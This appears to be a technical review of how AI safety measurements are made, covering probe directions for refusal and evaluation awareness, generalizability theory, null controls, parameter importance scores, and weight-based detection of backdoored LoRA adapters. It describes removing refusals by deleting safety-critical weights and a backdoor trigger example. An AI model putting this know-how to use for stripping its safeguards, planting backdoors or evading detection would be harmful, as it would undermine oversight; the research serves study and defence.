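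English directions for harmfulness and refusal look stable by this kind of test. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, built difference-in-means directions from 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts. Across five prompt configurations in Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports similarities of 0.98 to 0.99 when its authors recomputed a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B with new random seeds, and 0.94 when they reworded the refusal templates used to build it. The lowest similarity between any two of the 11 conditions was 0.85. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), increasing the prompts per direction from 32 to as many as 128 changed the results of steering by no more than 0.04. (Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does.)

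### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues developed in 1972, estimates how much of the variance in a set of scores comes from the thing being measured and how much comes from each choice made in measuring it. These estimates show which choices cause the most error and what would reduce it, which testing one change at a time doesn't show.

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with a writing test. The students are the object of measurement. The essay questions and the raters are facets, which are sets of conditions that the examiner would accept as interchangeable. The examiner has several raters mark every student's answers to several questions, then estimates how much variance comes from each source. In this example, adding questions reduces error faster than adding raters.

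Suppose researchers want to rank fine-tuned models by a harmfulness score, and they can vary both the test items and the wording placed around them. The generalizability coefficient depends on the error variance, $\sigma_\delta^2$, which shrinks as they average over more wordings and items:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}$$

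Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, after averaging over all acceptable wordings and items. The term $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is large when different models score higher under different wordings, and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is large when the same happens across items. The residual, $\sigma_{res}^2$, covers everything else. The researchers average over $k$ wordings and $n$ items. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and a common target is 0.80.

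Two hypothetical scores, A and B, both have a model variance of 4 and a residual variance of 12. Score A has a model-by-wording variance of 8 and a model-by-item variance of 1, while score B has a model-by-wording variance of 1 and a model-by-item variance of 8.

| Wordings | Items | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
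| 10 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Adding items fixes most of B's problem. But with a single wording, A cannot exceed 4/(4 + 8), or 0.33, because extra items only make the ranking of models under that wording more precise, and the ranking would differ under another wording.

A wording that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect this coefficient because the ranking stays the same. The dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, counts such shifts as error, so it is the relevant one when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold.

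*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show how repeated runs can give false confidence. In the simulation, language models graded 120 pieces of writing. Repeated runs with the same prompt and model agreed at about 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient was only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as acceptable alternatives. Five runs raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore also gave the simulated graders a shared preference for longer answers. Such a bias raises the coefficient because it is consistent, so a high coefficient can't establish validity.

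Tests of behaviour can have low coefficients too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of surrounding software, and reports a coefficient of 0.25. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 0 to 0.88, because there were so few models.

### Thirty-six directions for one concept

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) applied generalizability theory to activation scores for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually build the direction for these scores by difference-in-means, contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use. Harmfulness and refusal directions often come from the same method.

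Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use. The task text inside the framings was identical, byte for byte. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions for each model. Noël then tested how well each direction separated 400 other prompts, which were either questions about testing or real user requests. The score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

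Two earlier studies had opposite results on whether this kind of score rises or falls as models get larger. Noël obtained both results from the same four Qwen2.5 models. The three rows below differ only in the framing for ordinary use. They all use the same test framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is watching.

| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
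|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Correlations based on four models are normally very unreliable. Noël checked whether chance features of the test prompts had produced these correlations by recalculating the slopes on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The two sets correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of prompts in each half. The trends across these four models therefore depend mostly on the framing, although four models are too few to show how any one score generally changes with size. Positive and negative correlations also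 appeared in two other model series, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

The directions themselves also differed. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but with different halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is so high partly because the same task text appears on both sides of the subtraction, which cancels most of the text's effect. Even a single text gave almost the same direction as the full set. With the published materials of one earlier study, whose texts varied more, a direction from a single item had a similarity of only 0.14 to the full one.

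Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. With one pair of framings, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. Noël calculated that unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. As with score A above, the variance from framings favouring different models was much larger than the variance from items doing so, in this case 13.4 times as large. If the models really differ as much as the earlier results suggest, about nine pairs of framings would raise the coefficient to 0.80. A calculation that treats the two kinds of framing as separate facets gives a requirement of 56 test framings.

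These numbers depend on the models. The model's share was 3.2 per cent for Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent for OLMo-2. OLMo-2 also had the highest coefficient of the three series, 0.26, which is still far below 0.80.

Much of the remaining variance came from details that published methods leave out. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published description. They differed in choices such as which layers to include, whether to drop blank tokens or cut long prompts short, and how the prompt file marked line endings. These choices accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, the line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

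The framings are ordinary descriptions of tests and normal use, and the published method gives no reason to exclude any of them. This is a better answer to the objection that Noël chose the framings, and that anyone who deliberately varies them will find a lot of variance, than the one Noël gives. Noël replies that the correlations from both earlier studies fall within the range of the 36, but that range, from −0.99 to +0.94, includes almost every possible correlation. Noël acknowledges that the exact size of the framing effect depends on this set.

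### What a meaningless direction can score

A score can be repeatable and still perform no better than one computed from a meaningless direction. Null controls measure how well such a direction, or a probe trained on meaningless labels, would perform.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a version for trained probes. They were studying whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, represent parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are meaningless, a probe can only memorise which word has which label. They defined selectivity as

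$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent accurate on the control task, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech but 92.8 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could memorise so much that its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo's activations.

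Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The control may therefore be unrealistically simple. Researchers now adapt the control to whichever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave each position a random label. A harmfulness control could give each topic a random label.

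Noël needed a different control because a difference-in-means direction isn't trained on the labels of the test set. Suppose $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two sides of pair $i$. The control direction is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. If every $s_i$ is +1, this is the original direction. Random signs should remove its meaning but keep the texts, the pooling method and the search for the best layer.

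Noël compared these content-free directions with published scores for four models. The code released with those scores contained two prompt formats and no record of which one had produced them, so Noël tried both. Across the eight comparisons, the content-free directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. The two that exceeded it were both for Qwen2.5-7B, where the published score was 0.190 and the content-free average was 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. No model's published score exceeded its content-free average by two standard deviations under both formats.

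This is partly because taking the best of many layers raises any direction's score. The two kinds of test prompt also differed so much on the surface that word counts alone could separate them almost perfectly. When two groups differ in many ways, even a random direction will capture some of the difference. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the groups' mean activations and $\Sigma$ the covariance within them. The expected squared separation along a random direction, in units of the within-group spread, is roughly $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all coordinates. Noël used this to predict an average AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer and observed 0.60.

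Noël repeated the comparison on the harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to build refusal directions. Word counts separated the two sets equally well. Across evaluation awareness and refusal, only three of 11 model-concept combinations beat the content-free control by two standard deviations. The AUROC for refusal was so close to 1 that it could barely improve, so Noël used only the comparison with the control. That comparison suggests that a near-perfect AUROC on this test set is weak evidence that a direction is specific to harmfulness or refusal.

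The directions may still have such content, because random signs may not remove all of it. If every pair shifts the activation in the same way, flipping some signs shortens or reverses the combined shift, but neither change affects the score. This was probably a small problem for the published evaluation-awareness directions, whose pairs varied a lot and for which entirely random vectors gave similar results. It could matter more for harmful and harmless requests if the shift between them is large, because a control with shuffled labels might keep part of that shift. Some of the control's high score would then reflect harmfulness.

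### How much carries over to harmfulness

Harmfulness directions may be more stable than Noël's. Noël's direction contrasts framings, whereas a harmfulness direction contrasts requests, usually with the same instructions around them on both sides, so part of the instructions' effect should cancel. The similarity of 0.94 that Huang and colleagues found fits this expectation. But the instructions may also change how the model processes the request, and that effect wouldn't cancel.

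Truth directions are a closer comparison because they also contrast the content of statements under a shared instruction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic probes to separate true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. They compared the direction for the bare statement with the direction when "Is the following correct?" came before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. But differently worded instructions to judge the statement gave similar directions.

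The request for a judgment seems to have caused only part of the change in direction. In the controls, replacing the question with a nonsense sentence but keeping "Answer:" also changed the direction considerably, though by less. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left the direction close to the original. Much of the change may therefore come from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to answer. Harmfulness probes often read the last chat marker before the reply, so moving the reading point could affect them similarly.

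The accuracy of classifiers that detect malicious prompts can also depend on which layer and token they read. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations and tested them on datasets left out of training. At layer 31, reading the final token instead of the last token of the user's message raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43 to 65 per cent, but lowered it from 71 to 29 per cent on LLMail, a set of prompt-injection attacks. No combination of layer and token was best for every dataset.

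The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, may matter even more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6 per cent of the variance in the AUROC of deception probes to the choice of system prompt, and only 2.7 per cent to the layer. In a much larger model, the system prompt accounted for 71.0 per cent. This share may not carry over to harmfulness scores, because a system prompt can determine whether a model deceives but doesn't change how harmful a request is.

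*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes kept a similar AUROC on later versions of a model even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Noël's low coefficients concern the ranking of models, whereas a probe that flags requests has to rank requests. New wording could change the order of the models while leaving the order of the requests mostly intact. The two uses therefore need separate generalizability studies, one with models as the object of measurement and the other with requests.

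For harmfulness, both studies would need to vary the instructions, the requests, the layer and the token position together. Split-half agreement also needs testing in languages other than English, given the results for Yoruba. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a useful way to test the effect of instructions. It adds a 29-token reminder about intent to malicious and harmless prompts and compares it with a meaningless reminder of the same length. This separates the effect of the instruction's meaning from the effect of adding text.

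## How parameters are scored for their role in safety

Researchers also compute safety scores from a model's parameters. Importance scores rank individual parameters, or small groups of them, by how much the model's safe behaviour depends on them. Researchers use these rankings to look for a safety region, a subset of parameters responsible for the safe behaviour. Update scores summarise a whole set of parameter changes, such as those made by a fine-tuning run, in one number. Researchers can use them to flag a fine-tuned model as possibly unsafe before anyone tests it.

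### Estimating what happens without a parameter

Importance scores come from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parameters it can do without. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used pruning formulas to look for the parameters a model needs in order to refuse. They gave Llama2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions and collected its refusals. For each pair $x$ of an instruction and a refusal, they defined a loss that is low when the model is likely to give that refusal:

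$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{instruction})$$

Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero. Measuring the effect exactly would mean deleting seven billion parameters one at a time and rerunning the model after each. SNIP, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates all the effects together with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line around the parameter's current value. If parameter $\theta_i$ changes by $\Delta\theta_i$, then

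$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Deletion changes the parameter by $-\theta_i$, so the estimated effect is $-\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i$. SNIP takes the absolute value for each example and then averages over the dataset $D$:

$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The order of those two steps matters because the gradients of a model's log-probabilities average out to zero over text sampled from that model. The model itself generated the refusals, so averaging first could have cancelled most of the signal.

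Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a parameter whose deletion would make refusals less likely can get the same score as one whose deletion would make them more likely. A high SNIP score means that deleting the parameter would substantially change the probability of these particular refusals, to the extent that the straight-line estimate is accurate. It doesn't mean that the parameter is harmful, and a parameter that the model needs for refusing is closer to being protective.

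A low score doesn't identify harmful parameters either. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scoring parameters made the model slightly more resistant to some attacks, and suggested that those parameters may undermine safety. The formula doesn't support this interpretation, because a parameter that strongly held back refusals would score high.

Wanda, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, needs no gradients. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies a layer's $j$th input and adds the result to its $i$th output. Let $X_j$ be the list of values that the $j$th input takes over all the tokens in the refusals. Deleting the weight changes the output by $W_{ij}$ times each of those values, and the overall size of the change is

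$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For a single deleted weight, this is exactly how much the layer's output changes. But nothing in the formula depends on what later layers do with the output, so a weight can have a high Wanda score and no effect on whether the model refuses.

### Removing the parameters that ordinary tasks need

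To refuse a request for advice on committing fraud, a model has to understand the question, recognise the fraud and write a grammatical reply. Parameters involved in any of these steps can get a high importance score. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda scores, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tasks offer two options and the other three usually offer four. The refusal test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so a model that wrote only gibberish would also fail.

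Wei and colleagues therefore calculated a second set of SNIP scores on ordinary instructions and their answers. Within each row of a weight matrix, they took the top $q$ per cent of weights for safety, $S^s(q)$, and removed any that were also in the top $p$ per cent for ordinary tasks, $S^u(p)$. This step is called set difference:

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p)$$

Suppose a row has ten weights. If weights 2, 5 and 9 matter most for refusals and weights 5 and 7 matter most for ordinary tasks, set difference keeps weights 2 and 9. In Llama2-7B-chat, deleting weights chosen this way, which made up less than 3 per cent of all weights, removed nearly all refusals and kept average accuracy above 0.5. Wei and colleagues tried values of $p$ and $q$ from 0.1 to 90 and reported the best trade-offs, so the size of the region depends partly on that search.

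They also applied the idea to combinations of weights, splitting each weight matrix into components and removing only the part of the safety components at right angles to the components that ordinary tasks use. In one setting, average accuracy was then 0.58, and the model failed to refuse 71 per cent of plain harmful requests. Refusal and general ability are therefore at least partly separable in this model.

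Set difference keeps the parameters that rank high for refusals and lower for ordinary tasks. If a model uses the same parameters to recognise fraud whether the user wants to commit it or prosecute it, set difference may exclude them, even though the refusal depends on them. The final region is therefore better described as the parameters that refusal needs and ordinary tasks mostly don't, since it may not include everything that refusal needs.

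### Replacing the loss with a judge's rating

SNIP's loss depends on the exact wording of the refusals. A parameter that only makes the model write "I can't" instead of "I cannot" could score high without affecting safety. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replaced the loss with a rating from a judge, a separate model that estimates the probability that a reply is safe. If $s(y)$ is the judge's rating of reply $y$, the model's expected safety is

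$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[s(y)]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ is a reply that the model generates. The Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of a parameter is

$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

ESI uses the same Taylor expansion as SNIP, but with a change of size $\sigma(\theta_i)$ instead of a deletion. Qi and colleagues describe $\sigma(\theta_i)$ as the parameter's standard deviation and use it to estimate how far fine-tuning would typically move it. A parameter has only one value in a finished model, so the standard deviation has to come from a group of parameters, and they don't specify which group. If it is the whole weight matrix, $\sigma$ is the same for every parameter in the matrix, and ESI ranks those parameters by gradient alone.

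A model normally picks one token at a time, and a small change in a parameter either changes the pick or does nothing, so there is no useful gradient. Qi and colleagues instead replace each pick with a weighted mixture of tokens that changes smoothly with the parameters, then feed the mixture to the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. They keep only the tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies.

The three formulas can produce three different rankings. Imagine three weights in the same row of a matrix, scored on a single example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ for each:

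| Weight | Value | Input norm | Loss gradient | Safety gradient | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **6.0** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | **0.6** | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.6** |

Wanda ranks A first because A is by far the largest weight, even though it has the weakest input and changes to it barely affect the refusal. SNIP ranks B first because deleting B would change the refusal's probability the most. C is already close to zero, so deleting it would do little, but moving it by a typical amount would change the judge's rating more than moving A or B would. None of these rankings is wrong, since each formula estimates the effect of a different change.

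A high ESI means that changing the parameter would change the judge's rating, so any error the judge makes affects the score. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) reports that a smaller judge in the same series, Llama-Guard-3-1B, rated 99.4 per cent of replies from some broken models as unsafe, although the replies were just repeated tokens. GPT-4o checked 300 of these replies and found none of them harmful. If the larger judge makes the same mistake, parameters that keep sentences coherent will get a high ESI, and ESI has no set difference step to remove them.

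Qi and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge matters by adding random noise to the top 1 per cent of parameters in Llama3-8B. The share of harmful requests that the model fully complied with rose from 15.3 per cent to 59.1 when the parameters were selected using Llama Guard as the judge, and to 59.3 using GPTFuzz. GPT-4o graded the replies and counted only full compliance, so gibberish probably doesn't explain the increase. The test compared only the effects of the noise, so the two sets of parameters could differ but have similar effects. The two judges could also share the same errors.

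### Scoring neurons and searching for sets

Wei and colleagues call a single weight a "neuron", but many researchers use the word for a larger unit. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output of a layer together with the weights that produce it. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 neurons in this sense and about 16.8 million weights. The claim that safety depends on 3 per cent of a model's neurons can therefore mean different things in different papers.

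Qi and colleagues describe a neuron-level score by Zhao and colleagues (2025), which switches a neuron off and measures how much the model's internal representation of a request changes:

$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the normal representation and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the representation without neuron $N$. The method selects neurons with large effects across many harmful requests. A high score on its own shows only that the neuron helps the model process harmful requests, which could also be true of a neuron that handles English grammar.

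Scoring units one at a time can also miss backups. If either of two neurons can trigger a refusal, switching off one has no effect, so both score low, although switching off both would stop the refusal. Yu and colleagues consider existing importance scores unreliable and search for a whole set of units instead. They give each unit a switch, $m_u$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and train the switches to minimise

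$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{masked}}\big)\right] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the reduced model's outputs differ from the full model's. The second penalises every unit left on. A unit can be a weight, a neuron, an attention head (one of the parallel parts of a layer's attention step) or a whole layer.

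A unit that stays on belongs to a small set that can roughly reproduce the model's outputs on the chosen data. This doesn't entirely solve the problem of backups, because if two neurons are interchangeable, the penalty favours keeping only one, and which one is kept may vary between runs.

### Scoring an update by its effect on safe replies

A fine-tuning run changes many parameters at once, and their effects can add up or cancel out. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimate the combined effect with the Fisher information matrix. Imagine moving all of a model's parameters a short distance in some direction, then comparing the probabilities of its replies before and after. Some directions barely change the probabilities, while others change them a lot. The Fisher matrix describes this sensitivity in every direction:

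$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

The average is over prompts $x$ and the model's own replies $y$. Each diagonal entry is one parameter's average squared gradient, and the other entries show how pairs of parameters act together.

Springer and colleagues measure lost safety, $\Delta u$, as the fall in the average log-probability of safe replies. For a small update $\Delta\theta$, they show that

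$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

Unlike SNIP's estimate, this one has no first-order term. Springer and colleagues assume that the original model already gives ideal replies to the safety prompts, so the slope there is zero and any loss first appears in the second-order term. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Moving the more sensitive parameter by 0.1 causes a loss of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while moving the other by the same amount causes a loss of 0.005.

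Real Fisher matrices are too large to compute directly. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has about 4.2 million entries, and its Fisher matrix would have about 17.6 trillion. Springer and colleagues use a random projection, $P$, to compress the 4.2 million entries into 4,096 numbers. They estimate a compressed Fisher matrix, $\hat F$, from 100 safe replies in a public dataset called BeaverTails. If $\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix and $\text{vec}(\Delta W)$ lists its entries, the Overlap Score is

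$$\text{OS} = \big(P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^{\top}\hat F\,\big(P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big)$$

A high score means the update is large in directions that strongly affect the probabilities of those 100 replies. Because the score is quadratic, doubling the update quadruples the score, so more training can raise it even if the direction of change stays the same. Reversing the update leaves the score unchanged, so an update that made refusals more reliable could score as high as one that weakened them. Real models can improve in this way, although the assumption that the original model is ideal rules it out in theory.

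The small sample also limits the score. If each of the 100 replies contributes one gradient, $\hat F$ can register movement in at most 100 of the 4,096 compressed dimensions. At least 3,996 of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure its sensitivity along its main directions, must then be zero. Springer and colleagues present the sharp drop in the eigenvalues as evidence that safety depends on relatively few directions, but only the pattern among the nonzero eigenvalues can support that claim.

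The score is meant to assess risk before safety failures appear, but developers can compute it only after fine-tuning because it requires the final weight change. In the reported experiments, it mostly tracked harmfulness when fine-tuning changed all the parameters, but not clearly when fine-tuning used LoRA.

### The shape of a LoRA update

Spectral statistics describe a LoRA update without running the model at all, which makes them attractive for screening the thousands of adapters that people share online. An adapter stores two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $\Delta W = BA$ is the change to a weight matrix. A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into simple components and gives each one a strength, called a singular value. Spectral statistics summarise the size of these values and how unevenly the update is spread among them. Here are two imaginary updates with four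 components each, where $\pi_k$ is the share of the $k$th value in the total, $\sigma_k/\sum_j \sigma_j$:

| Statistic | Formula | Values 4, 0, 0, 0 | Values 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$ | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral norm | $\sigma_1$ | 4 | 2 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_k \sigma_k^2/\sigma_1^2$ | 1 | 4 |
| Share of the largest value | $\sigma_1/\sum_k \sigma_k$ | 1 | 0.25 |
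| Entropy, $H$ | $-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$ | 0 | 1.39 |
| Effective rank | $e^H$ | 1 | 4 |

The two updates have the same overall size, measured by the Frobenius norm, but one consists of a single component. The formulas include no measure of harm, so researchers get a safety score by training a classifier on the statistics of adapters they have already labelled good or bad.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026) used the weights of LoRA adapters to score them for backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. For example, one adapter makes a model print "HACKED" whenever it sees "cf". The researchers calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices and used logistic regression to combine the 20 numbers into a "poison score". They trained a classifier for each of three model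 families on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifiers made no errors on 100 new adapters per family.

The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, so the result doesn't show that the score would detect other attacks. Each model family also needed its own classifier. The most informative statistic was the share of the largest value in Qwen, entropy in Gemma, and the kurtosis of the update's entries (a measure of how extreme the largest ones are) in Llama. A high poison score means an adapter resembles the poisoned adapters in the training set more than the clean ones. The score doesn't measure harmfulness in general, since someone can fine-tune a model to comply with harmful requests without using any trigger.

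An update's size is more useful in some studies than in others. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the two norms were the weakest of their five statistics, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.65. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The difference may come from how each team made its adapters.

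Paul's experiment shows how the training method can affect such a score. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The "healthy" ones learned to imitate good replies. Most of the "drifted" ones were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. He reversed the preferences, so these adapters learned to favour the worse reply. A classifier separated healthy from drifted adapters perfectly, but it may have learned to distinguish DPO from imitation.

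Comparing DPO adapters with each other avoids that problem. Paul trained some adapters on reversed harmlessness preferences and others on reversed helpfulness preferences, using the same training settings. The full set of statistics, which also included the directions of the main components, separated the two groups perfectly, although the test set had only five adapters. Norms alone failed in a pilot with six adapters (AUROC 0.275). They grew with the number of training steps in both groups, so they mainly measured the amount of training.

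Paul also built adapters without training, by converting directions in activation space into weight changes meant to weaken refusal. The classifier trained on DPO adapters gave all of them lower drift scores than any DPO adapter. The untrained adapters left the model unable to write coherent text, so it is unclear whether the classifier would fail in the same way on working adapters made by other methods.

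## Whether the same parameters are found each time

If a safety region is a real part of a model, researchers should find roughly the same region whichever harmful requests they use to look for it. Li, Su and colleagues call this property convergent identifiability in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (February 2026). They reported only low to moderate overlap between regions found with ten datasets, and concluded that current methods don't find a stable region. But their measure of overlap is so strict that even a method that worked well could get a low value.

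### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues tested four methods, counting SNIP and Wanda as one. Of the other three, SafeNeuron selects the neurons whose removal most changes the model's representation of harmful requests. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter to make the model safer, then selects the largest 20 per cent of the entries in the adapter's matrices. SafeLayer searches for a block of consecutive layers.

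For each method, they took the harmful requests from the original study and added nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. The samples had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. If $S_0, \dots, S_9$ are the ten sets of parameters that a method selects, their intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

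The top line counts the parameters the method selects with all ten datasets, and the bottom line counts those it selects with at least one. For SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR, the models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For SafeLayer, the models were two from the Llama family and two smaller ones, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini.

| Score | What it selects | Ten-way overlap | Overlap without task-related components |
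|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Parameters | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Parameters | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda also cover different cutoffs. In Llama-2-7B, SNIP's overlap rose from 0.29 for the top 1 per cent of parameters to 0.42 for the top 9 per cent. NLSR's lowest overlap was in Mistral, and its overlaps in the other two models were 0.39 and 0.45.

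NLSR's figures may understate the agreement, because an adapter can store the same update in many ways. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size, $(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA$. Two training runs could therefore learn the same change to the model and still have their largest adapter entries in different places.

The last column shows the overlap after Li and colleagues removed everything that also ranked highly for ordinary instructions. They interpret the drop in overlap as a sign that safety and general ability are entangled in the parameters. But some drop is likely whenever researchers subtract one noisy measurement from another. In classical test theory, if two scores with equal variance each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, their difference has a reliability of only 0.5.

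SafeLayer gave a mixed result. Its first stage compares activations for pairs of harmless requests with those for pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. In all four models tested, the two kinds of pair began to diverge at about the same middle layers whichever dataset Li and colleagues used. The second stage is meant to find the exact block by scaling its parameters and counting how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model then refuses.

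Li and colleagues could not reproduce this second stage. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, and neither matching refusal phrases nor using GPT-4 as a judge gave the published count for the unmodified Llama 2. GPT-4's labels were probably not the cause, since their agreement with one researcher's labels was 0.88 to 0.98 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. When Li and colleagues changed the dataset, the refusal counts peaked at different layers, including layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2.

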